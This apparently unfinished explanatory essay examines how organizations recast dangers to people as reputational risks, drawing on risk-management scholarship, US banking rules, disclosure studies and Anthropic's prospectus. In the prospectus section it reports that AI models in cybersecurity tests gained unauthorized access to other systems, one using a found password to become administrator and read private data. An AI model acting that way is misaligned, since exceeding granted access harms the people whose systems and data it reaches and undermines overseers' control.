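# How organizations turn substantive risks into reputational risks, and what gets lost

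## How a danger to people becomes a risk to reputation

Reputational risk is the chance that an organization loses standing with customers, investors, regulators or the public. Managers did not treat it as a separate category, with its own officers and procedures, until the 1990s. Within a decade, scholars of accounting and regulation were warning that organizations could focus on it at the expense of the dangers themselves. The warning applies wherever an organization's work can hurt people, including in car making, medicine, banking and, more recently, the training of frontier AI models. Staff at the companies that train these models may learn of a danger well before anyone outside does.

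In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a pressure cooker company reports that the lid lock wears, and that after about two years of daily use the lid may fly off and scald anyone nearby. At the first meeting, the agenda item is "lid lock, burn hazard", and people argue about changing the part. At the second, it is "lid lock, complaints and claims", because legal and customer service staff now attend and that is what they handle. At the third, it is "press exposure". The group drafts a statement, picks a spokesperson and closes the item without fixing the lock.

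The engineer reported a substantive risk: the chance that an activity harms people, property or society, whether or not anyone learns who caused it. At the third meeting, people dealt with a reputational risk instead. Recasting happens when people come to treat a substantive risk as a reputational one and base their decisions on the reputational risk. A firm that worries about press coverage but also replaces the lock has not recast the risk. Recasting can happen even when the worry about the press is justified, as the cooker firm's may be. It changes what the people in the room will accept as having dealt with the problem.

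### Where the category came from

The best-known account is Michael Power's *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), a lecture to accountants that Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, expanded into a short book. He dated the boom in risk management to two events in 1995. Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed under losses that one of its traders had hidden, and Shell tried to dispose of Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil storage buoy, at sea. Campaigners organized a boycott of Shell's petrol stations, particularly in Germany, and the company lost money and began a sweeping internal review. New journals, conferences and job titles such as "chief risk officer" followed.

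Brent Spar is an odd founding case for the worry that organizations neglect real dangers. According to Power, calculations had shown that sea disposal was the least harmful option for the environment, but Shell had failed to explain this to the public or to the groups that cared. On those figures, Shell had chosen the option with the lowest substantive risk, and its reputation still suffered badly. Managers could fairly conclude that reputation can collapse independently of the harm done, and that somebody should manage it separately. But a department set up to do that will also be managing reputation separately when the danger is real.

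Power drew a second lesson from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm whose collapse suggested that the acts of a few employees can bring down a whole organization. Accountants had traditionally judged whether something was material, or important enough to report, largely by the amount of money involved. Power argued that reputation "turns the concept of materiality upside down" because the media and the courts can amplify a minor fine into a serious loss. If anything may threaten reputation, managers have to manage everything, which explains his title.

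Power's central idea is secondary risk, the risk that people whose job is to manage a primary danger will be blamed or lose standing. His model was auditing, where the primary risk is that the client's accounts contain a material misstatement. From the 1980s on, the big firms' methods also came to cover the risk that the auditor would lose money or reputation over the job. Power saw the same shift elsewhere. The press expected new British rules on money laundering to lead accountants and lawyers to send the authorities a wave of "defensive" reports to protect themselves. University referees protected themselves by writing blander and blander references, until employers hired consultants to get the information that references used to give them.

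Power based part of this history on a reading of twenty years of accountancy magazines that he himself called impressionistic. The date has some independent support. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), an American bank regulator, made reputation one of nine categories of risk for its examiners in 1995, according to the preamble to *Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), a rule by the OCC and a second American bank regulator, the FDIC. But that programme grew out of a reorganization of bank supervision that had begun in the late 1980s, so Brent Spar was probably one origin among several.

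Power also considered the objection that in a company whose main asset is its brand, the primary and secondary risks look like the same thing, so managing reputation is perfectly rational. He granted much of this, but answered that individual staff still have reason to fear being blamed themselves. A simpler answer is that the two risks coincide only from the company's point of view, since the company's loss is a different quantity from the harm other people suffer.

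### Rankings, regulators and translation

Reputational risk can arise without a scandal. *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity* (Power, Scheytt and colleagues, 2009) examines English universities, which were under pressure from outside bodies that evaluate and rank them. A university can fall in a league table without having harmed anyone, but the rankings still created reputational risk. Universities changed particular practices in response, and a more general anxiety about their standing spread. The paper uses "logic of organizing" to mean that reputation had become a pervasive guide to what an organization pays attention to, rather than just an entry in a risk register. Managers were pushed towards defensive and legalistic ways of protecting what they had.

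Public regulators have a similar problem. *A theory of risk colonisation* (Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell, 2006) distinguishes societal risks, such as threats to health or the environment, from institutional risks, which threaten the regulators themselves through liability, bureaucratic failure or lost reputation. A plainer magazine version, Henry Rothstein's *Colonised by Risk* (2006), describes roughly the following sequence. An agency takes on a societal risk and sometimes fails to control it, because knowledge is uncertain, money is short and some firms do not comply. Where oversight is loose, such failures can go unseen for years, as happened in the early 1990s when British officials failed to enforce controls on BSE, or mad cow disease, in abattoirs. Then governments tighten audit and scrutiny. Officials now have to record failures, anticipate new ones and define new kinds, and each new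 kind is another threat to the agency. They respond by describing their work in terms of risk, because a statement of probability acknowledges in advance that failure is possible.

The institutional risk then colonizes the societal one, in that the agency's need to account for itself shapes how it sees what it regulates. Rothstein's examples are offenders on probation, mental health patients and children in the care of welfare services, all of whom became risk management problems as the state held its agencies to account for failures. He gives illustrations and does not count cases, so we learn more from the theory about how the process works than about how common it is. If the theory is right, more accountability may not cure recasting, because scrutiny is part of what drives it.

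Colonization is wider than recasting, because it includes the spread of risk language to matters that nobody used to describe that way. Translation fits better. Power wrote in 2004 of "organisational translations of risk". After the crimes of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered his patients, a question about murder became a question about systems for registering and monitoring doctors. *Organizing risk* (2020), a research review that Power co-wrote for the *Academy of Management Annals*, generalized the idea. It criticized earlier studies for tending to assume that an object has a single, stable meaning as a risk, and proposed the term "risk translation" for the ways in which that meaning changes, with political consequences. One such consequence can be a change in who owns the risk, and therefore in who decides what evidence counts and when the work is finished. With the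 pressure cooker, a burn hazard belongs to engineers, who will want wear tests, while press exposure belongs to the communications staff, who will want to know which journalists have called.

### Lying, crisis communication and honest mistakes

An organization can recast a danger to people as a risk to its reputation without anyone asserting what they believe to be false. Every sentence in the cooker firm's minutes may be true, including the one about how the press might take an interest. Recasting can still lead to lies later, when somebody asks the firm a direct question.

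Recasting does not require bad intentions either. The people at the three meetings each did their own job. Power was emphatic that individual professionals, such as teachers, accountants, lawyers and doctors, cannot be blamed for protecting themselves, because it is "completely rational" for each of them to do so and none has reason to stop alone. Together, they end up hiding their honest opinions or expressing them in what he described as coded form, wrapped in disclaimers. An inquiry that looks for the person who decided to put image first may therefore miss the recasting, because there may be no such person.

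Crisis communication is different from recasting a danger as a reputational risk, and it is often necessary. A firm that recalls a cooker has to tell the owners, answer reporters and keep its account of events straight, and it would be negligent to do this badly. That work follows from a decision about the lock, whereas in the invented case it replaced the decision. The two can look identical from outside for a while, but a useful test is whether a good week of press coverage would be enough for the firm to close the file, which would mean it had recast the risk.

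Sincere error is the third thing to distinguish. If the engineer's colleagues test the lock, misread the results and conclude in good faith that it is safe, better tests would correct them. Better tests would not help a group that has stopped asking whether the lock is safe. Some cases are borderline, such as what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalization of deviance, in which people slowly get used to warning signs and sincerely believe they are safe, but also have reasons to want to believe it.

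### The quarrel over reputation risk in American banking

The regulators who had helped to make reputation an official category were using it routinely while scholars argued that it gets too much attention. When examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, find a problem, they issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that the bank fix it. By the OCC's count, examiners listed reputation as a concern in about a quarter of these demands in 2017 and in about 17 percent over the whole period from 2016. It was the primary concern in only about one in eighty, and when examiners did list it, they nearly always listed another concern too.

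In early 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) stopped examining banks for reputation risk. The Federal Reserve followed in June. On 7 April 2026 the OCC and FDIC issued a rule that forbids their staff to criticize or penalize a bank, or press it to drop a customer, on grounds of reputation risk. The rule defines the term as any risk that a bank's conduct could harm public perception of it for reasons "not clearly and directly related" to its finances or operations. The definition applies whatever label the bank or examiner uses, which suggests that the drafters expected the concern to return under other names.

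The agencies' reasons were partly statistical. The OCC found that its ratings of reputation risk did not predict bank failure after controlling for the standard supervisory ratings of a bank's condition, which cover factors such as capital, earnings and liquidity. Demands for correction that mentioned reputation did not predict failure either. The agencies added that most damage to a bank's reputation affects its balance sheet through risks they already examine, such as credit or operational risk, that examiners cannot foresee what the public will resent, and that the effort diverts staff and money from risks they can measure. The last complaint is close to Power's. They also had a political reason, arguing that a vague category lets an examiner's opinion of a lawful business pass for a prudential judgment.

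Opponents of the rule pointed to the bank failures of spring 2023, when depositors fled. The agencies replied that depositors had lost confidence in the banks' finances, which the rule's definition of reputation risk excludes. That is correct, but the definition excludes every fear about a bank's solvency or operations, and the fears that remain are unlikely to cause a run. Another objection bears more directly on harm to people. Some commenters said that attention to reputation had let examiners step in early against predatory practices and had deterred scandals such as the opening of fraudulent accounts. The agencies answered that the laws against such practices remain in force and that they will keep examining banks for compliance. That is a reasonable argument for looking at the harm itself, but the agencies' statistics do not settle the point, because the OCC tested only whether banks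 failed, not whether they mistreated customers.

The political dispute is about "debanking", the closing or refusal of accounts because of a customer's views or line of business. An executive order of August 2025 said that regulators had used reputation risk as a pretext for it. Several commenters on the rule said the agencies had not shown that regulators' concern with reputation had caused any debanking, and the agencies answered that the potential for misuse was reason enough. The Federal Reserve (2026) argued in the statement published with its own proposal in February that regulators should not direct the allocation of credit. Sharon Thiruchelvam's *Amid debanking drama, banks try to say ‘no’, safely* (2026) said that banks' ability to turn a customer away had become "a political football".

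The OCC and FDIC rule took effect on 9 June 2026, according to Goodwin's *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk* (2026). A week earlier, the federal bank regulators had jointly removed the term "reputation risk" from a further set of shared documents. The Federal Reserve's parallel proposal was open for comment until 27 April, according to Winthrop's *OCC and FDIC Codify the Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk*. The rule binds the regulators, and banks may still weigh their own reputations, but the pressure has since shifted to the banks. In October the OCC reported that the nine largest banks it oversees had used reputation risk policies to deny services over social, political and religious views and over lawful activities, according to Compliance Week's *OCC report on ‘debanking’ at nine largest US banks* (2026). Experts cited in Compliance Week's *Banking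 experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) quickly disputed the report, saw political motives in it and called reputation risk very real.

Removing the term "reputational risk" from the examiners' manual does not stop the people who run a bank or a cooker factory from worrying about reputation. An organization can recast a danger to people as a risk to its reputation at several points between an engineer's report and an agenda item about the press. Managers weighing the harm may count only the part that would affect the firm. The warning passes up through people who each have a reason to soften it. Someone chooses the wording, perhaps with a lawsuit in mind. Executives decide which research to fund, publish or stop. Planners write safety documents that people come to treat as safety itself. If something goes wrong, officials decide how much to disclose and how broad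 an inquiry may be.

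## Which harms a measure of reputation counts and which it misses

A manager who counts only the harm the company itself would suffer will often fix a different problem from a manager who counts all the harm. A small model with invented figures can illustrate this.

### A simple model

Let p be the probability that a harm happens in a given year, and let S be its severity, the total damage to other people in any convenient unit. The substantive risk is the expected harm, p × S.

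The company's own expected loss needs two more quantities. Let q be the probability that somebody notices the harm and traces it to the company, and C the company's loss if they do, including lost customers, dearer loans, fines and damages. Then

reputational exposure = p × q × C.

Severity, S, does not appear in this formula, so it affects the company's exposure only if a worse harm is more likely to come to light or costs the company more when it does. Often both are true, and then exposure is a fair guide to harm.

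An AI developer might have two problems. Its chatbot sometimes produces offensive output, and users post screenshots of it. Criminals also use the developer's model to write messages that defraud people who have never used the chatbot and don't know a model was involved.

| | p | S | q | C | Expected harm | Reputational exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive chatbot output | 0.5 | 2 | 0.9 | 20 | 1 | 9 |
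| Fraud against non-users | 0.5 | 200 | 0.05 | 40 | 100 | 1 |

The fraud does a hundred times as much harm as the offensive output but creates only a ninth of the exposure, even though the company would lose twice as much over the fraud if anyone traced it. Suppose the company has money for one project, which would halve the probability of whichever problem it tackles. A project on offensive output would cut exposure by 4.5 and harm by 0.5, while a project on fraud would cut exposure by 0.5 and harm by 50. A manager who ranks the projects by exposure will choose the one on offensive output, even with no errors in the figures.

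The formula also treats p and q alike. Halving either one lowers the exposure from offensive output to 4.5, but only halving p also halves the harm. A company lowers p by making the product safer. It can lower q by keeping fewer records or by never asking which frauds involved its model, which is usually cheaper. A manager who turns down a study of fraud victims to save money also keeps q low, even without intending to conceal anything.

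Other harms would give different results. When a pressure cooker scalds its owner, the owner knows who made it, which makes q high. C may also be large, so even a firm that cared only about its reputation would have a good reason to change the lock.

### The ceiling on what a company can lose

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal scholar and economist Steven Shavell showed that people or companies whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause take too little care, because a court cannot collect more than they own. They also have less reason to buy insurance, since part of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne. Shavell was writing about legal liability, but the same reasoning applies to reputation, because a company that has already lost all its customers has no more standing to lose.

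Suppose the AI developer is worth 1,000 units and also faces a possible catastrophe with a probability of 0.001 and a severity of 100,000. The expected harm is 100, the same as for the fraud. Everyone would notice the catastrophe and know its cause, so q is 1. But C is capped at 1,000, so the exposure is 0.001 × 1 × 1,000 = 1. The catastrophe therefore has the same exposure as the fraud, although nothing about it is hidden. If it were ten times as severe, the expected harm would rise to 1,000 and the exposure would still be 1.

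The most a company can lose is its whole value, which can be very large. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, as Combs (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*. American transport regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety measures. At that rate, Anthropic's whole value corresponds to about 115,000 deaths. Few industrial accidents have come anywhere near that number, but some of the outcomes people discuss for frontier AI go well beyond it. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts on AI risk judged that 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had more than a 10 percent probability of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. The examples of a catastrophe were more than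 a million deaths, which is far above the equivalent of Anthropic's value, and a loss of more than $100 billion, which can be well below it.

Insurance may not cover all the losses from a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that such losses could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and perhaps of the whole insurance industry, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

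The ceiling also limits what a penalty can do about harms that people rarely trace. In the economic theory of optimal penalties, the expected penalty for an illegal act should equal its full cost to society, as Wehrly explained in *CEJS Fellowship Summary*, a note on research into polluting firms. Wehrly counted both legal sanctions and lost reputation in the penalty, so the law has more to do when the reputational part is small. In the model, the expected penalty is q × C and the cost to society is S, so C must equal S divided by q. For the fraud, that is 200 divided by 0.05, or 4,000, which is four times what the developer is worth. Even closing the company would not be a large enough penalty unless somebody first raised q to at least 0.2, by finding many more of the victims and tracing the messages back.

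### What share prices show

Economists have measured part of C using share prices. They compare a company's share price around the first news of misconduct with the price they would expect from general market movements. The difference is an estimate of everything investors expect the company to lose. The economists then subtract fines, damages and clean-up costs, and call the remainder the reputational penalty. It reflects expected losses from customers who leave and from lenders and suppliers who ask for better terms. This penalty is narrower than C, which includes legal costs. The studies also cover only misconduct that came to light, so they can't be used to estimate q.

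*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that firms that broke environmental laws lost a statistically significant amount of market value, but that the losses were about the same size as the legal penalties, leaving almost no loss to attribute to reputation. Firms with larger penalties also lost more value. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measured price changes over two days. The researchers had documented fines for only 148 of the cases, so the comparison between losses and penalties rests on less than a third of the sample.

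Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the original analysis and confirmed its result. They then applied the analysis to more recent violations. Share prices fell less than before, and the reputational penalty was again too small to distinguish from zero. Wehrly worked on both papers, so the check was not fully independent. A few notorious polluters may also have suffered large reputational losses even though the average was near zero.

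Accounting fraud, by contrast, costs firms far more in lost reputation than in legal penalties. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 firms that the American securities regulator had pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm, and the loss of reputation was more than 7.5 times as large. According to a breakdown published by the University of Washington, for each dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out and about $3 more. The additional loss consisted of $0.36 for expected legal penalties and $2.71 for lost reputation.

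That last figure, $2.71, depends on the method, because the researchers counted as reputation any loss they could not assign to a fine or to the correction of false accounts. If investors also concluded that the business had worse prospects than they had thought, the figure includes some of that loss. The sample is also old, and American enforcement has changed since 2002. But the figure would have to be far smaller to resemble the result for pollution.

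One explanation for the difference is who gets hurt. A firm that falsifies its accounts cheats its investors, who set its share price and can charge it more for capital. People who live downwind of a chemical plant may not be its owner's customers, in which case they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere.

Armour, Mayer and Polo tested this explanation directly in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), using penalties announced by Britain's Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange. These bodies normally announced nothing until an investigation was over, so investors learned of the misconduct and the fine at the same time, which makes the change in share price easier to interpret. The average reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine. The loss appeared when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, but not when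 it had harmed third parties. In an earlier version of the paper, announcing a fine for harming third parties even had a weakly positive effect on the share price, perhaps because investors had feared something worse. The evidence comes from one country's financial regulation, so it would be rash to apply the exact ratio to software or factories. However, the pattern agrees with the American studies and supports giving third-party harm a low C in the model, apart from any legal fine.

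### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed in the United States have to describe their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. A harm to an outsider is material only if it might turn into a cost for the company, so companies have to report something close to their own exposure.

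Defenders of this test, known as financial materiality, argue that harms to other people eventually cost the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. Others want companies to disclose serious harms to people even when those harms would never cost the company anything, a test known as impact materiality. A rule that requires disclosure under both tests is called double materiality.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI harms do come back in this way. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents, recorded between January 2016 and September 2026, in which AI had caused harm, and 18,229 filings from 328 listed companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Two language models sorted the incidents, and the passages about AI in the filings, into the same 24 kinds of risk. The main model agreed closely with a human coder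 on samples of 100. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could then check whether a company had disclosed that kind of risk before the incident, and whether it did so in its next filing. Most of the other incidents involved no company that files with the SEC.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Google's parent, Alphabet, disclosed a type of risk that matched the chatbot incident, both before and after it happened, but disclosed nothing that matched the harm to the Turkish outlets.

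In half of the 1,901 incidents (950), the company disclosed that kind of risk neither before nor after the incident. The researchers call these incidents "missed." In 845, the company disclosed the risk both before and after, and in 99 only after. In the remaining seven, the risk dropped out of the company's filings for reasons unrelated to the incident.

Disclosure rates varied widely by type of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, in which a system breaks, makes errors or comes under attack. They did so for 2 percent (4 of 169) of what the researchers call social system harms, which include disinformation, surveillance, damage to the supply of reliable information and the concentration of power. The filings gave advance notice of 1 percent of social system harms, compared with 29 percent when the researchers randomly shuffled the kinds of risk among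 each company's incidents. The gap between the two categories also appears within single companies. Alphabet had disclosed the risk beforehand in 66 percent of its system failures and none of its social system harms.

Of the 951 incidents whose kind of risk appeared in a filing at some point, 525 had at least one relevant passage that named an outside victim. For another 365, the passages named only the company as the party that would suffer, through liability, fines, lost revenue or damage to its reputation. Such passages were most common for failures of AI systems, which are also the incidents companies disclose best.

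The share of incidents that companies' disclosures missed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and toxic content that demean whole groups, it fell from 85 percent before 2024 to 3 percent since, but for social system harms it fell only from 99 percent to 96. Individual incidents had little to do with the improvement. When a company had not disclosed a risk before an incident, it added the risk to its next filing only 9 percent of the time. Companies started to disclose many kinds of risk at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT and as European rules were arriving, and the data cannot separate the effects of the two. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents.

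The results for fraud fit the researchers' theory poorly and only partly support the model. Companies did not disclose the risk in 42 percent of fraud incidents. Most of these involved somebody else misusing a system, for example to run scam advertisements with faked video on Facebook, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. That fits a harm with a low C. But companies disclosed fraud more often than discrimination or violations of privacy, contrary to what the invented table above would suggest.

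Company size also matters. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk in advance for only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of 72. This is probably because investors judge a risk against the whole company, so an injury that would alarm a small firm's shareholders may be immaterial at Amazon.

Allmendinger and colleagues also provide rare information about q. The databases held 3,828 incidents of malicious AI use, and in 1,706 of them the records named no company that had provided or deployed the system, so someone had noticed the harm but not traced it to a company. Because the researchers could match only incidents with a known company, malicious use made up 43 percent of all incidents but 8 percent of the matched ones. The study therefore covers least well the harms for which the model predicts the largest gap between harm and exposure. The databases also depend on press coverage, so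 they omit harms that no journalist noticed.

The headline figure has other limits. OpenAI is not among the matched companies because it was not listed, although it had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. The matching was also generous, since a vague sentence about a kind of risk counted as disclosure even if it barely described what happened. With seven broad categories instead of 24, the missed share falls to 42 percent, and it would still be 26 percent if a warning about any AI harm counted. Most importantly, the researchers observed disclosures, not costs. A missed incident may have cost the company nothing, or the company may have failed to disclose a real cost. They think the first explanation is more likely for social system harms, and the studies of share prices give some support to that view.

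Securities law is not the only source of this pattern. Saeri and colleagues read annual reports and other public documents, such as AI governance frameworks, from 200 of the world's largest companies. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination in 85 percent of cases but misalignment in only 15 percent. Misalignment is the danger that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Almost no company in the sample mentioned the concentration of power or the race to deploy AI at the expense of safety, though the surveyed experts had put both among the most severe risks. Companies whose role in AI gave them the most responsibility for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. The documents date from early 2026, before Anthropic listed its shares.

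Companies can write more about AI risk without giving more information. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) processed 9,821 annual reports from British listed companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025. Only 4.3 percent of the 2025 reports gave an account that the researchers considered substantive, with a specific mechanism and concrete controls. Seven reports in the entire collection disclosed a harm that AI had already caused.

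### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes new shares to buyers, on 26 October 2026. It describes dangers to people in unusual detail, but in terms of losses to investors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives their length as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing.

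The law requires risk factors to explain what could reduce the value of a company's shares. Anthropic introduced its own as scenarios that "could adversely affect our reputation and brand", along with its business and finances, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). In one passage that Ortutay quotes, Anthropic wrote that its models might develop faster than its safety measures, which could make "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" more likely and so damage the business. Accidents that injure people appear in the same list as new laws and bad press because each could lose shareholders money.

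This translates a danger into another kind of risk, but that alone does not show recasting. Anthropic could have decided every safety question based on harm to people and still had to write these pages the same way.

The case for the prospectus is that Anthropic included the worst possibilities. It wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed system settings and accessed a person's private information. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. In a passage quoted by Nolan, it also admitted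 that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline". Mills called the prospectus "an unusually candid warning".

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, objected that the filing presents harms from AI only as possible costs to Anthropic. He noted that it lists even the company's frankness as a risk, because its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". He found one passing mention of people relying too heavily on AI and none of workers losing their skills. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harms to everyone else. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti has an interest in the proposal, because he runs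 a register of AI harms that would supply material for such a statement. His examples of people left out, such as a Dutch resident wrongly flagged by a fraud algorithm, also involve other organizations' systems. His main argument seems to be that investors' documents are the wrong place to look for harm to the public, and that no document of equal weight covers it.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats the alignment of its models mostly as an ordinary engineering matter. He thought the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it was playing down the danger "quite a lot". The filing's sentence about existential risk does attribute the concern to unnamed people, and it gives no probability.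 Nolan reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Before the filing, Semafor had wondered in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the lawyers would handle such a risk, and mentioned an Anthropic researcher who put the odds of extinction above 10 percent.

Both critics have a point, and the ceiling on losses explains part of what they describe. Shareholders lose their whole stake whether a competitor drives Anthropic out of business or AI kills everyone, so for someone deciding whether to buy the shares, the two outcomes differ only in probability. A document written for that reader has no natural way to convey that the second is incomparably worse. But the ceiling doesn't explain the passive voice, and Anthropic could still have given its chief executive's estimate.

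Investors bought $81.3 billion of the shares, which closed their first day of trading 17 percent above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Some buyers may have thought the warnings exaggerated, while others may have fully believed them and judged that the possible gains were worth risking their stake. The price doesn't show which view buyers held, so it is poor evidence about the danger to people.

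### When reputation does discipline companies

A serious argument for letting companies worry about their reputations is that fear of a falling share price may lead them to fix problems that no law yet covers. Courts take years to act and legislators often take longer, but investors can push the price down within two days of a newspaper report.

Allmendinger and colleagues cite two cases in its favour. After an independent audit showed that commercial AI systems were less accurate for some groups of people than for others, the providers narrowed the gaps. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in their financial filings. Those records were already public, so putting them in front of investors seems to have made a difference. Saeri and colleagues add that when Britain required listed companies to report their carbon emissions in annual reports,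 the companies cut them by about 8 percent relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Most of the people who benefit from lower emissions have no dealings with the company, so reputation can sometimes protect third parties. In all three cases, however, someone outside the companies had first made the harm visible.

The model supports the defence when people notice a harm quickly, can tell who caused it and can take their business elsewhere, and when the damage is small compared with the company's worth. Cheated customers, misled investors and users of a rude chatbot are usually in that position. In the chatbot example, the company has nine times more to fear than the harm would justify. The model supports the defence much less when the victims have no dealings with the company, when thousands of people each lose a little without knowing why, or when the harm could exceed everything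 the company owns.

Governments can make reputation cover more harms by raising q or C. Allmendinger and colleagues want public authorities to turn harms that now cost companies nothing into financial risks, for instance by fining them. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine online services up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue, and the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. AI safety institutes can evaluate models but cannot fine anyone. These penalties may work well, but then the law is providing most of the discipline, as it did for the polluters. Fines set as a percentage of revenue are also far below the ceiling, so they cannot come close to matching the damage from a catastrophe.

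AI developers also share part of their reputation. According to Ortutay, Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation, even if Anthropic's own models were not involved. Each developer therefore bears some of the reputational damage from its rivals' accidents, and they bear some of the damage from its own. That gives developers a reason to press each other for common safety standards, but it weakens each one's reason to spend more on safety when the others don't. Inside a company, safety staff may still find that they can get a danger onto the agenda faster by describing the threat to the brand than by citing the number of people it could hurt.

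## How warnings change as they pass up an organization

An engineer who finds a dangerous fault can rarely order the repair. Someone has to persuade a manager, who has to persuade another manager, and each has other business to deal with. In *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993), management scholars Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford called this "issue selling", meaning middle managers' efforts to draw their superiors' attention to an issue and shape how they understand it. The manager decides when to raise the issue, whom to involve and how to frame it. For example, a manager could present a worn lid lock as a burn hazard, a warranty cost or a potential lawsuit.

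Managers gauge how receptive top management is before they raise an issue. In *Reading the wind*, Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (1997) asked middle managers what made it a good or bad time to do so. The managers most often mentioned a top management willing to listen and a supportive culture, and fear was among the things that discouraged them. A later study of 42 hospital managers, summarized in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*, defined an issue as any event, development or trend that could affect the hospital's performance. Like the materiality test in securities law, that definition covers a danger to outsiders only if it could also affect the organization.

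The first person to translate a danger into the organization's terms is therefore often the one who most wants something done about it.

### Responsible-AI staff and the argument from bad press

Technology companies employ "responsible AI" staff to look for bias, privacy violations and other harms in AI systems. These specialists can usually recommend changes but not require them, so they have to persuade others in the company to act.

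Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Most described responsible AI work as reactive. The most common reasons for acting were "catastrophic media attention" and the media's declining tolerance for the status quo. About 40 percent did the work outside their official jobs.

Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people from 13 companies for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*. All 16 named fear of bad press as a major motive for prioritizing responsible AI. Six recommended keeping a list of other companies' public failures, and one called pointing to such failures "the most effective thing". Good press had little effect.

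Other specialists avoid moral vocabulary. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. One of them, called Kate in the paper, very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and told them she was there to help them make "a better product". An intern at a company that depended on user engagement was on a team that had to show the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that concrete while he was there.

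Those interviews took place before most of today's AI products existed. The broadest recent account, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. It found that companies now have specialist roles and many have routine procedures for testing fairness, where individual advocates once had to improvise. But more than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies often gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Many specialists still told leaders that responsible AI would benefit the company in the long run through customer trust, a stronger brand and fewer legal problems.

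Most of this evidence comes from interviews, and only two of the 161 studies were controlled experiments. The interviews show which arguments staff think work, and these may differ from the arguments that actually do. The studies are mostly about fairness and transparency, so they are only indirect evidence about staff who work on catastrophic risks.

Some practitioners may think about risks in institutional terms from the start, so they have nothing to translate. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) reports interviews with people who build AI agents. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, most very rarely reasoned from values such as fairness. Many answered in terms of the law, company policy or the business practices that went with their jobs. When such a person is the first to notice a danger, they may report it as a compliance question, and nobody further up will know that it could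 have been described differently.

### What the argument buys and what it costs

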